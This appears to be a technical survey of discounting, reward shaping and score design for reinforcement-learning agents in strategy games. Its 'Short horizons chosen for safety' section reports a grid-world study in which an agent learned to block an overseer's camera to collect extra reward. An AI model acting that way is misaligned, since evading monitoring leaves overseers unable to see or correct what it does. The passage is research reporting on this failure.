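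Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, tested how γ affects the performance of TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous control. The task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop for up to 1,000 time steps. They trained five agents for each value of γ and scored them without discounting.

| γ | Discount horizon in steps | TD3 | TD3 with reward tweaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 523 | 970 |
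| 0.98 | 50 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 3,120 | 3,161 |
| 1 | none | 1,474 | 1,331 |

The paper describes TD3 as failing above γ = 0.99, but its averages show almost no drop in performance at 0.995. Performance collapses at γ = 1, and the experiment tested no values between the two.

Reward tweaking keeps γ low and changes the reward instead. A second network learns a substitute reward from pairs of recorded stretches of play, so that the stretch with the higher true total also gets the higher discounted total. In principle, such a reward always exists for γ above 0. The simplest one divides each reward by $\gamma^t$, but this only cancels the discount and brings the noise back. At γ = 0.99, it would multiply a reward at step 1,190 by about 156,000. A more useful solution rewards the agent in advance for reaching states with a good future, so the agent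 would receive part of a city's later income as soon as it founded the city. Constructing that reward exactly would require already knowing the optimal values. The learned version helped a good deal at 0.98 and a little at 0.99, but could not make γ = 1 work. It also needs much more computation, and results from one robot are weak evidence for strategy games.

There is no universal ceiling on γ. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), Nguyen, Le and colleagues trained agents to adjust a genetic algorithm while it runs, a task whose episodes vary greatly in length. A variant of DQN learned well at γ = 1, but PPO had trouble with variance. A claim such as "γ above 0.99 is unstable" is hard to apply without knowing the algorithm and the length of the time step.

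### Why low discount factors can fail on their own terms

Neural-network agents with a low γ often fail to learn even their short-term objective well. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) investigated why in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They tested agents on a chain of 50 states with a reward at the left end and a penalty at the right end, where moving left is correct at any γ. An agent that stored each state's value separately learned this at every γ. Agents whose estimates shared parameters between neighbouring states failed when γ was below a threshold, which was higher when more states shared a parameter.

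A common explanation for why learning fails at low discount factors is that the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best, becomes too small. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this by multiplying all rewards by 100, which makes the gaps 100 times larger, and by adding 100 to all values, which makes the gaps relatively smaller. Neither change moved the threshold discount factor much. They concluded that the problem is how much the gaps differ between states. With one reward at the end of a chain, the gap 50 steps away is about 0.6 times the gap next to the reward at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.006 times at γ = 0.9. They suggest, subject to further tests, that training to minimise the average squared error fits the large values near the reward and may leave errors far away that exceed the tiny gaps there.

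Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. Since $\log \gamma^k = k \log \gamma$, each extra step to a reward then changes the estimate by the same amount. Averaging the logarithms of random outcomes underestimates the value, so the algorithm first averages a little on the ordinary scale and then updates on the logarithmic one. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the network learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains. The method solved the chain at low discount factors. On Atari games its best γ was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for ordinary DQN, and much lower values such as 0.5 brought no improvement.

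This remedy is of limited use for an agent that neglects cities, because it helps the agent learn a short-term objective accurately, and at γ = 0.96 per turn the city is worth 0.2 points while the unit is worth 3. A low γ can still be right when the time limit is short. In one of their small tasks, a far-sighted agent that didn't know about the 12-step limit went for the large reward first and ran out of time for the small one. In a strategy game, it is better to include the number of remaining turns in the agent's input.

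### Raising the discount factor during training

If short horizons are easier to learn and long ones are what the game requires, an obvious compromise is to begin with a low γ and raise it. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they set

$$\gamma_{k+1} = 1 - 0.98\,(1-\gamma_k)$$

which lengthens the discount horizon by about 2% each time. After 20 million steps γ reached 0.99, which implies a start near 0.95.

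At that point the average score was higher than with a constant 0.99 in four of five games. Q*bert improved in every run, and its average rose from 7,960 to 13,031. The gain in Seaquest was less consistent. Two runs scored above 11,000, but the other three scored about 2,600, lower than every run with constant γ. By 50 million steps much of the advantage had disappeared. Scores rose in all six games tested only when François-Lavet and colleagues also started with a higher learning rate and lowered it over time, so the schedule for γ accounts for only part of the improvement. When they let γ rise past 0.99 in Q*bert and Seaquest, the network greatly overestimated values and scores fell severely.

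OpenAI Five, a team of PPO agents that learned the video game Dota 2, is the largest demonstration that PPO can work with horizons of thousands of steps. A Dota 2 match lasts tens of thousands of time steps. OpenAI reported in 2018 that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. At about 7.5 decisions a second, this increased the time for a reward to lose half its weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with various horizons, and the longest, 6 to 12 minutes, gave the best play. However, OpenAI Five also had frequent intermediate rewards and an enormous amount of experience. The planning-loss bound suggests that plentiful data make a long horizon practical.

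Raising γ during training can teach the agent early on to avoid investments. If the Atari schedule were applied per turn, starting at 0.95, the objective would favour the unit over the city for the first 39 updates of γ. By the time it favoured the city, the agent may have almost stopped founding cities and have too few examples to learn from. François-Lavet and colleagues saw a similar problem in Seaquest, where agents settled into a poor routine under a low γ and escaped only with more random exploration. A designer can reduce this risk by starting the schedule above the value at which the main investments begin to pay off (0.977 here), or by keeping exploration high until γ has passed that value. Multiplying the rewards by 1 − γ also helps, because it keeps the critic's outputs at a similar scale as γ rises.

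### Several horizons in one agent

An agent can also learn with several values of γ and choose among them. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) trains 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and level of exploration. Before each game, a bandit algorithm picks a policy based on recent undiscounted scores, balancing trying out different policies against repeating the best so far. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Since the horizon and the exploration vary together, the result doesn't show how much the choice of horizon contributed. But selecting by undiscounted score is sound, because a short-sighted policy can't be chosen merely for earning a high discounted return.

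Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, choose a different mixture of discount factors in each state. Their agent learns ten sets of action values, with γ from 0.5 to 1, and a small network weights them according to the agent's position. They train the weights against an undiscounted target. They first confirmed that the best γ depends on the task. In a foraging game, it rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as they spread the rewards further apart. They then switched the agent between three grid-world tasks, and it earned returns of 36 to 40 throughout, close to what the best single discount earned on each task. But in five runs of the third task, the network gave more weight to discounts that do poorly there on their own. The agents in those runs still reached the large reward but collected the small ones less reliably. The agent stored all its action values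 in tables, so it remains open whether the method works when neural networks estimate them.

Samiei and colleagues also warn anyone testing an agent at different horizons that it may not choose an investment steadily more often as γ rises. In one of their examples, the agent can take 10 points now or follow a path that brings 0, then 50, then −50. It prefers the second option only when γ lies between about 0.28 and 0.72. An investment with heavy later costs can therefore look attractive at a moderate horizon but bad at very short and very long ones.

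### Discounts that depend on the state

Discounting only at the end of a turn is a discount that depends on the state, with the rule set by hand. Wang and colleagues let a small network learn the rule, within the range from 0.9 to 0.999. The naive way to train it is to minimise the critic's one-step error, but this fails for a simple reason: the learned γ multiplies the uncertain part of the target, so the network can reduce the error by making γ small. In their test the discount did collapse, to about 0.911 in nearly every state. AdaGamma instead minimises

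$$\big(r_t + \gamma(s_t)\,V(s_{t+1}) - G_t^{(n)}\big)^2$$

where $G_t^{(n)}$ is an n-step return with a separate reference discount that the network cannot influence directly. The learned values then averaged 0.971 and varied between states.

AdaGamma raised the average score on a simulated humanoid from 5,371 to 6,908 when used with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards some randomness in its policy. The gain with PPO was smaller, from 412 to 477. A fixed γ equal to the learned average did worse than AdaGamma, so varying γ between states seems to matter. Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial with about a million users of a delivery platform. Coupons chosen by AdaGamma brought in more orders than those chosen by standard SAC, at nearly the same rate of subsidy.

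None of these tasks involves a slow investment, and there are reasons to doubt that the method would help with one. Its target covers only five steps and relies on the critic's estimate for everything after that. If the critic gives young cities no value, the learned discount has no information to correct that error. Discount factors also multiply from step to step, so a few states with γ = 0.9 between a city's founding and its first income would remove much of the city's value.

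### Other ways to weigh the future

Hyperbolic discounting replaces the exponential weight $\gamma^t$ with 1/(1 + *kt*), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. It describes human and animal choices better, but it can reverse an agent's preference as a choice gets closer. With *k* = 0.1 per turn, the city is worth 1.0 today and the unit 3. If the agent makes the same choice 50 turns from now, in a game long enough to collect all the income, the city is worth 1.3 and the unit 0.5 as seen from today. An agent that applies the formula afresh every turn will therefore keep planning to found a city later while building a unit now.

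Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, avoid this by counting all delays from the start of the game. Their agent approximates the hyperbolic curve with a weighted sum of exponential discounts, learns values for each, and shifts the weights as the game goes on. It beat the version that restarts the count at every step in 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. Both agents used hyperbolic discounting, so the result doesn't show that it works better than exponential discounting. The timing also looks wrong for a Civilization-type game, because an agent that is impatient on turn 0 and patient on turn 50 would build units when founding cities is most valuable.

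One can also drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step. The critic then learns how far future rewards exceed the average $\bar r$, using the one-step error $r_t - \bar r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue for this objective in tasks that never end. In games with a fixed number of turns, the average per turn ranks policies exactly as the undiscounted total does, so only the learning algorithm differs. An average per action would again reward the agent for giving fewer orders. Li and colleagues remark that the approach has received little attention in deep reinforcement learning, and there are no results with it on a game of this kind.

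### Short horizons chosen for safety

Some AI safety researchers want agents to be short-sighted, and have proposed myopic reinforcement learning since at least 2018. They reason that an agent trained only on immediate reward has no incentive to spend many steps preparing to cheat its overseers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a version of this in *MONA* (2025). Their agent optimises each step separately, but its reward includes an overseer's judgement of how promising the step is for the future, so the foresight comes from the overseer. In one grid world, the designers want a single box pushed into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it sees a box there. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera first and then push in more boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. However, a MONA agent cannot discover a long-term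 plan from its results. It would found cities only if the overseer already rated founding them highly, and where the overseer's judgement is poor, it will play worse than an agent that learns from the final outcome.

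## Choosing rewards when the score has many parts

Even with a long discount horizon, an agent can play short-sightedly if its reward favours quick gains. In a Civilization-type game the obvious reward is the change in the visible score, which is a weighted sum. If $x_{i,t}$ is the amount of part *i* at time *t* (citizens, technologies, units, gold and so on) and $w_i$ is its weight, then

$$S_t = \sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t} \qquad r_t = S_{t+1} - S_t$$

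### How a weighted sum misleads

In the running example, the unit adds 3 points to one part of the score on the next turn. Founding the city first takes 2 points from population, and the later income of 0.2 points a turn is spread over population, technology and wealth. The score also changes for unrelated reasons, such as a lost battle or a finished wonder. Suppose these other changes are independent from turn to turn, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent must then detect the unit's 3 points in one turn of noise, but the city's 18 points in 120 turns of noise, which has a standard deviation of about 22 points. It needs over three times as many examples to detect the city's effect, even though that effect is six times larger. The parts of the score that respond quickly therefore shape the policy first, and once the agent prefers units, it gathers few further examples of cities.

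Discounting makes this worse in a way that is easy to overlook. With γ = 1, the changes in score add up to the terminal score minus the initial one, so the agent maximises the terminal score. With γ below 1, rearranging the sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(S_{t+1}-S_t) = \gamma^T S_T - S_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t S_{t+1}$$

Apart from the constant $S_0$, this is a weighted average of the scores during the game. In a game of 200 turns with γ = 0.99 per turn, the terminal score has about 13% of the weight and the scores of the first 50 turns have almost 40%. The agent gains by having points early, even if it ends the game with fewer.

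Changing the weights only partly helps. A designer could add 5 points for each new city, but the agent might then found cities on worthless land, or neglect its defences to found more. The right weight for a soldier depends on whether an enemy is near, so a sum with fixed weights can't capture it. A player's own score also leaves out the rivals, so weakening the leading rival earns no reward unless the designer subtracts the rivals' scores.

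### Victory routes that exclude one another

The summed score is a particularly poor guide when a game has several ways to win. Terra Nova's standard reward is for good play in general, but each type of victory has its own requirements. A science victory requires every part of a space shuttle, and a domination victory requires sacking every rival's capital. A cultural victory requires more tourism than each rival's accumulated culture, and a diplomatic victory requires 12 votes at a congress that meets every 30 turns. McInroe notes that the buildings and policies that speed up science don't directly advance culture or influence over city-states.

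Suppose the designer measures progress on each route from 0 to 1 and rewards the total. A player who is 60% of the way along all four routes scores 2.4 without winning, while one who has completed the shuttle and is 20% of the way along the other three wins with only 1.6. Rewarding progress only on the most advanced route would encourage the agent to specialise, but preparing to switch routes would earn nothing until the new route overtook the old one. Neither rule accounts for a rival who is about to win.

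The main options differ in how much feedback they give and in whether they change the objective:

| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The game's own score | No design work, and feedback on most turns | Favours early points and can conflict with winning |
| Hand-made shaping (extra rewards for steps such as founding a city) | Brings in expert knowledge and can favour slow investments | The agent may collect the extra rewards instead of winning |
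| Potential-based shaping (extra rewards that cancel out over a game) | Early feedback with the same best policy | Cannot repair a wrong objective, and a bad choice slows learning |
| Win/loss only | Rewards exactly what the designer wants | One result per game, so the agent needs many games and some early wins |
| A separate value estimate for each part | Each estimate is easier to learn and to check | Leaves the objective as it is, and adding the estimates can count benefits twice |

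The last option concerns the critic, so a designer can combine it with any of the others.

### Score and win/loss in the first StarCraft II baselines

Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of the first and fourth options in *StarCraft II*, a real-time strategy game in which players mine resources, build bases and armies, and win by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. They trained three network designs against the game's easiest built-in opponent using A3C, an actor-critic algorithm related to A2C. Each design had 100 runs of 600 million steps with randomly chosen settings. No agent learned to win a game under either reward.

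The Blizzard score adds up a player's unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Spending minerals on a worker moves value from one part of the sum to another, so it doesn't lower the score at first, as building a city in Freeciv does. Even without that initial loss, most agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their original workers mining and built nothing more.

In 2017, the best StarCraft agent trained with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss learned to lift its buildings out of the enemy's reach until the 30-minute limit brought a tie. This was a sensible response, since the agent never received the reward for a win. Agents have since reached grandmaster level, so the failure was due more to the methods and training of the time than to the game itself.

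*On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that, at a low difficulty level, an agent busy raising its Blizzard score could miss its best chance to attack the enemy base. Win/loss rewards worked about as well as hand-made ones against weak opponents, but relatively poorly against a strong one.

### Why potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

Hand-made rewards can go wrong in surprising ways. In a well-known case from 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the added reward and proposed a safe one. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number for how promising it looks, and adds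 to each reward the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the shaped rewards from time *t* to the end of the game at *T*:

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1-t}\gamma^k\big[r_{t+k} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+k+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+k})\big] = G_t + \gamma^{T-t}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential of every state in between appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and both times with the same power of γ. Only the first and last potentials remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the last one disappears too. Taking the average over games then gives, for any policy π,

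$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from the value of every action in a state, so the actions' ranking and advantages stay the same. A policy that was best without shaping is still best with it. The agent gains no extra reward by going round in a loop, because it loses on leaving a promising state what it gained on entering. Without further knowledge of the game, no other form of added reward can guarantee that the best policy stays best.

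Suppose that each city adds 10 to the potential in the running example, with γ = 1. Founding the city then gives an immediate reward of −2 + 10 = 8 points. The agent loses those 10 extra points when the game ends, so the total is still 18.

The proof has conditions that a program can easily break. The shaping term must use the agent's own discount factor, γ. An agent that discounts at 0.99 but receives the plain change Φ(s′) − Φ(s) gets an extra reward of 0.01 × Φ(s′) at every step, so it gains by reaching promising states early, just as in the calculation for the visible score. The potential must also be zero at the end of the game. Otherwise, the agent is rewarded for the material it holds at the end and may delay a win to collect more. The same happens if the program cuts a game off and treats the cutoff as an ending without setting the potential to zero.

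Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy even when the objective is short-sighted. In the running example, the unit is the better choice under the discounted objective at γ = 0.95 per turn, and it remains so with any potential. Early in training, shaping might lead the agent to found cities, but further training would teach it to stop.

### Why shaping still changes what an agent learns

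The proof is about the best policy, which agents rarely reach. Before that, shaping can greatly affect what the agent learns. With an untrained critic that outputs zero, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the earlier calculation gave the city an advantage of −0.6 and the unit 3. With the potential of 10 per city, the city's advantage rises to about 9.4, and training reinforces founding cities from the first update. If the designer instead gives each unit a potential of 10, the unit's advantage rises to about 13, and training pushes the agent further towards units. In theory the agent can still recover, but only if it keeps founding cities often enough to learn their value.

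*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for Q-learning with a table of values, shaping rewards with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial value of every action in state *s*. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping rewards and a learner with these adjusted initial values make identical updates. They also behave identically under the usual ways of choosing actions, which depend only on differences between values.

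Potential-based shaping is therefore a first guess at the values, which experience later corrects. A poor guess can keep the agent from ever finding the goal. Wiewiora notes that in tasks with a goal to reach, starting values that are too low can make the search take exponentially long. A neural network has no table of values to fill in, so the equivalence is no longer exact, but the same idea applies. Once a critic has fully learned the shaped values V(s) − Φ(s), the potentials cancel in the one-step error and shaping has no further effect.

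The best possible guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, and lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential close to it. With that potential and γ = 1 in the shaping term, founding the city in the running example immediately earns −2 + 20 − 18 = 0, while the unit earns 3 + 0 − 18 = −15, so even an agent that looked only at the immediate reward would choose correctly. As with reward tweaking, a designer who knew these values would hardly need to train an agent, but rough estimates of them can still reduce how far ahead the agent has to look.

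Adding a constant to the potential also matters, although it doesn't change how the potential ranks states. With γ = 0.99, a constant of 10 lowers the reward of every step before the last by 0.1. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how well shaping works depends on the agent's initial values and the game's own rewards, and that adding a suitable constant can improve it.

### A value estimate for each part

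A critic that predicts only the total return has to capture the effects of population growth, war and research in a single number. Splitting the reward into parts lets it predict several simpler quantities instead. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) trained a separate set of action values, or head, for each part, and had the agent take the action with the highest total value across heads.

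On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, their agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for the human benchmark and 6,673 for the best earlier agent. Part of the gain came from knowledge of the game built into the agent, which had a head for each object, constructed from about 1,800 value functions for reaching particular places on the maps. But in a simpler fruit-collecting task, splitting the reward also beat ordinary DQN with an identical network and without game-specific knowledge.

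Adding up the heads' values can mislead an agent in Civilization-type games, because each value assumes that the agent will afterwards do whatever is best for that part of the score alone. Suppose that 100 gold can buy either a library worth 10 points of science or soldiers worth 10 points of defence. The science and defence heads each value the gold at 10, so the agent counts 20 and prefers the gold to a sure 15 points elsewhere, though the gold can buy only 10. Victory routes that exclude one another would cause the same error on a larger scale. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) explains that a later method, RD², avoids the error by evaluating every head at the same next action, the one with the highest total. An actor-critic agent avoids it too, because every head predicts what will happen under the actor's actual policy, and those predictions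 add up correctly.

One part of the score can also outweigh the rest. In an early version of the Ms. Pac-Man agent, scores rose to about 10,000 and then fell. Van Seijen and colleagues found from recorded games that when only a few pellets remained, the values of the ghost-avoiding heads outweighed those of the pellets, so the agent finished levels less often as it got better at avoiding ghosts. They fixed this by scaling the combined value of the point-scoring heads to between 0 and 1 and reducing the weight of the ghosts to match. An agent with a separate head for military danger could stop expanding for the same reason.

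The largest test of separate value estimates was in Honor of Kings, a game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers at Tencent trained an agent with a variant of PPO, using γ = 0.998 and λ = 0.95. The agent's critic had five heads, which estimated the value of collecting resources, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on turrets and the enemy base, and winning. They grouped the rewards using expert knowledge and the size of each head's prediction errors, and calculated the total value as a weighted sum of the five heads' estimates.

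The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against highly ranked public players. In a separate comparison with equal training time, an agent with the split critic played better than one with a single value estimate. The match results also depended on a curriculum, 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs.

The weights were set by hand and look short-sighted. Killing an enemy hero earned 1 point and destroying the enemy base only 2.5, so with this discount a victory 1,000 steps away was worth about a third as much as an immediate kill. The weights still worked, probably because kills, gold and destroyed turrets lead directly to victory in this game. *Hokoff* (2024), a later collection of Honor of Kings data, describes similarly weighted rewards with the opponents' rewards subtracted, so that one team's gain is the other's loss. In a Civilization-type game, killing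 units leads to victory much less reliably.

Separate heads also help with diagnosis. After the designer forces the agent to found a city, a good critic's population estimate should soon recover from the initial loss, and its technology estimate should rise. If the technology estimate alone doesn't respond this way, the designer knows to examine that head.

### Generals.io: superhuman play from wins and losses

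*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an agent can learn to make slow investments from win/loss rewards alone. Generals.io is an online strategy game played on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells, much of it hidden. Each player expands from a base, called the general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Each ordinary cell a player owns produces one soldier every 50 turns.

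Capturing a neutral castle is the game's equivalent of founding a city. It uses up 40 to 50 soldiers, and the castle then produces one soldier every second turn. The player therefore needs 80 to 100 turns to recover the soldiers and is weaker until then. In the two-player game that the agent learned, each player makes one move per turn, so a turn is also a time step.

The agent is a transformer with 15 million parameters. Its input is a tensor with 38 layers that describe the map and what the player remembers of it, plus a record of the opponent's total army and land over the last 512 turns. It started from random parameters and learned by PPO in self-play, with the same network controlling both sides. The only reward was 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser at the end of the game. Games averaged about 730 turns.

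The discount factor γ was 1 and λ was 0.9. With this λ, an advantage estimate gives an error 50 turns ahead only about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one, so the final result could do little directly to reinforce taking a castle long before the end. The critic must have learned that gaining a castle made a win more likely. This fits the earlier calculation, in which an accurate critic made up for a low λ. The ablations did not vary γ or λ, so we don't know how much these values mattered.

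Over two months on the public ladder, where the site matches players for rated games, the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 games and came first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, records that include 15 games played later.

Straka and colleagues also tested whether potential-based shaping would have helped. They trained eight smaller agents on one GPU each, four with win/loss rewards only and four with added shaping. With *a* and *l* for the agent's army and land, and *a′* and *l′* for the opponent's, the potential was

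$$\Phi = 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(a/a')}{\log 1.6}\right) + 0.3\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\log(l/l')}{\log 1.3}\right)$$

where "clip" limits each term to between −1 and 1. They measured strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 150 points corresponds to winning about 70% of games.

| Training | Shaped agents' average lead | Share of direct games won |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | about 150 Elo | 75% |
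| 48 hours | about 90 Elo | 65% |

The shaped agents started slightly behind, then moved well ahead. After 48 hours, the results depended on the random seed. Two pairs of agents were level, and in the other two the shaped agent still led by 152 and 219 Elo. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to shrink further with more training, but they did not train a shaped agent for as long as the final agent, so shaping might have made the final agent even stronger.

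This potential itself encourages short-sighted play around castles. If both players have 150 soldiers and one spends 45 on a castle, that player's army term immediately falls by about 0.23, while the reward for winning is 1. Shaping still sped up learning, presumably because land and army size always matter, while castles matter only occasionally.

### An earlier agent that attacked too much

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained a convolutional network to imitate moves from 16,320 games with strong human players, then improved it by self-play with PPO and λ = 0.95. With win/loss rewards only, the agent became over-aggressive. It spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced opponents could fend off. With potential-based shaping, it built up more land and castles, took fewer risks, and won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the version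 trained without shaping.

Their potential weighted castles at 0.4 and land and army at 0.3 each, so it rewarded the investment directly. The finished agent, which also trained against a pool of its predecessors, reached the top 25 on the ladder after 36 hours on one GPU. It still had faults, such as getting stuck in one mode of play. In one recorded game, it kept capturing castles without reacting to an attack.

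The newer agent won 22 of 23 games against this older one and lost the other because of a failed connection. The two studies used different networks, opponents, value estimates and amounts of training, so the comparison does not show which difference removed the aggression. The shaping experiment suggests that the amount of training was at least part of the reason.

### What made win/loss rewards workable

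An agent that moves at random almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away, so at first the reward contains almost no information. Straka and colleagues found that training directly on the full game was ineffective. They began with the two generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance in stages, up to 17 to 28. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent. This curriculum let the agent win early in training without changing the reward. The agents trained with shaped rewards used it too, so the experiment doesn't show whether shaping could have replaced it.

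The final agent trained for seven days on four GPUs. Judging by the batch sizes, it played about 40 billion turns, or some 55 million games of average length. The paper's new simulator made this possible. It peaks at 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU, although training ran at well under 1% of that speed because the neural network took up most of the time. The older simulator reached 8,800 turns a second on a 64-thread machine, so it would have needed more than 50 days just to play the games.

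Two changes that need little computation also helped. Many moves are made when the game is already decided, so the agent trained only on the quarter of moves with the largest estimated advantages, positive or negative, which halved the time per update. In 24-hour tests, agents that discarded some of the moves in this way ended 150 to 250 Elo ahead of those that used them all. Playing with a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones added another 65 Elo on average after the early phase of training.

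A Civilization-type game is harder to learn from wins and losses than Generals.io, which has two players, one way to win and one move per turn. With six equally strong players, each wins one game in six on average. A 300-turn game with 30 actions per turn has 9,000 time steps. The CivRealm agent's 2 million steps would cover about 220 such games, so a win/loss reward would have given it about 220 results.

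With a budget of that size, a designer needs intermediate rewards. The safest choice is to keep the win or loss as the objective and add a potential that compares the agent with its rivals and includes slow investments such as cities. If the aim is the terminal score, changes in score with γ = 1 are a sound reward, and a potential for cities can offset the initial drop in score. When the designer can run more games, they can test whether agents trained without the potential catch up, as they partly did in Generals.io.

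## Testing the score against final outcomes and learning a better signal

A designer who rewards the visible score, or builds a potential from it, assumes that a higher score now usually means a better result at the end. Freeciv allows a direct test of this, because a program can save a position and play it to the end many times. Liu and colleagues published such a test in October 2026, and also trained a language model to predict the results and used its predictions to reward an agent.

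### Playing a position to the end

Their software, CivHarness, loads a saved position and starts several copies of the game from it, each with its own random seed. In the test, Freeciv's built-in AI players then play every copy, or branch, to the last turn. If $R_i$ is the player's final score in branch *i*, the value of position *s* is the average over *K* branches:

$$Y(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i$$

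For Freeciv, *K* was 8. Liu and colleagues compared two positions only when their average final scores differed by more than twice the combined standard error. For example, if final scores from each position have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of eight has a standard error of about 2.1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3. They would then treat any gap below 6 points as undecided.

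A decidable pair of positions is a scoreboard trap if the one with the higher visible score *S* has the lower value:

$$S(s^+) > S(s^-) \quad\text{and}\quad Y(s^+) < Y(s^-)$$

In the running example, the positions just after building the unit and just after founding the city form a trap, because the agent has 5 more points in the first (3 against −2) but ends the game from there with 15 fewer (3 against 18).

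The value depends on who plays the rest of the game. The built-in players may hold a city that the agent would soon lose, or waste an advantage that the agent could use. The branches also start from the true position, including enemy armies that the player can't see, so a low value sometimes reflects a danger the player could not have known about.

### How often the score misleads

The same procedure works for any game that a program can restart from a saved position. The table shows the share of decidable pairs that were traps in eight games.

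| Game | Visible score | Trap rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | lead in the race to bring pieces home | 8% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | value of the pieces on the board | 16% |
| Hearts | penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | running score | 26% |
| 2048 | running score | 31% |
| Go (9 × 9 board) | area held | 39% |
| Othello | lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the player with fewer discs usually did better in the end, so the reversed score would have predicted the result better than the visible score itself. Holding many discs in mid-game tends to give the opponent more moves. Stronger play could give different rates, since most of the board-game programs were deliberately weak and the Hearts players chose cards at random.

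In Freeciv, the trap rate falls from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 29% just before the middle and 8% in the last tenth. Some of this fall is automatic, because late in the game the visible score is already close to the final one. The early rate, which is worse than chance, matters more for short-sighted play because players have most to gain from founding cities in the opening.

Longer games seem to make the score less reliable. Its average correlation with the final score was 0.81 in games of 60 turns, 0.53 at 70 turns and 0.12 at 80, while the trap rate rose from 30% to 54%. However, there were only ten games of each length, and a correlation from so few games can easily be off by 0.3. The replay value's correlation with the result also dropped, from 0.98 to 0.58, so the 80-turn games were harder to predict by any method. The trap rate does not simply keep rising with length, since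 the 26% in the table comes from 40 games of 120 turns.

Most of these pairs join positions from different games, with different maps and neighbours. Liu and colleagues also compared the agent's own training games that began from the same save. Traps made up 23% of such pairs on turns 10–29, about 20% up to turn 69, and 7–10% after that. From turn 30 on, traps were 1.6 to 7 times as common as in pairs with different starts, where the luck of the map makes the score look more reliable. But each position was played out only once, so some of the traps must be due to bad luck later in the game.

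Civilization V's score has a similar weakness. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) predicted the winners of eight-player games from the state of play on each turn. The visible score ranked an eventual winner above a loser 82.5% of the time, and a neural network with more information about technology, culture, cities and diplomacy did so 86.5% of the time. The score was reasonably accurate only for domination victories, and players who won in other ways often did not lead on score.

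### Training a judge on the replays

Playing eight games to the end after every move would be far too slow for training. Liu and colleagues therefore trained CivTelescope, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict which of two positions would end with the higher score. Its input is a text description of each position, listing the scores, gold, technologies, cities and units the player can see.

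The 10,800 training pairs came from replays by the built-in players and from the agent's own games. Each pair combined positions from two games with clearly different final scores, taken at most ten turns apart. The judge learned to pick the position from the game with the better final score. Because a language model may favour whichever position comes first, each pair was shown in both orders during testing and the answers were averaged.

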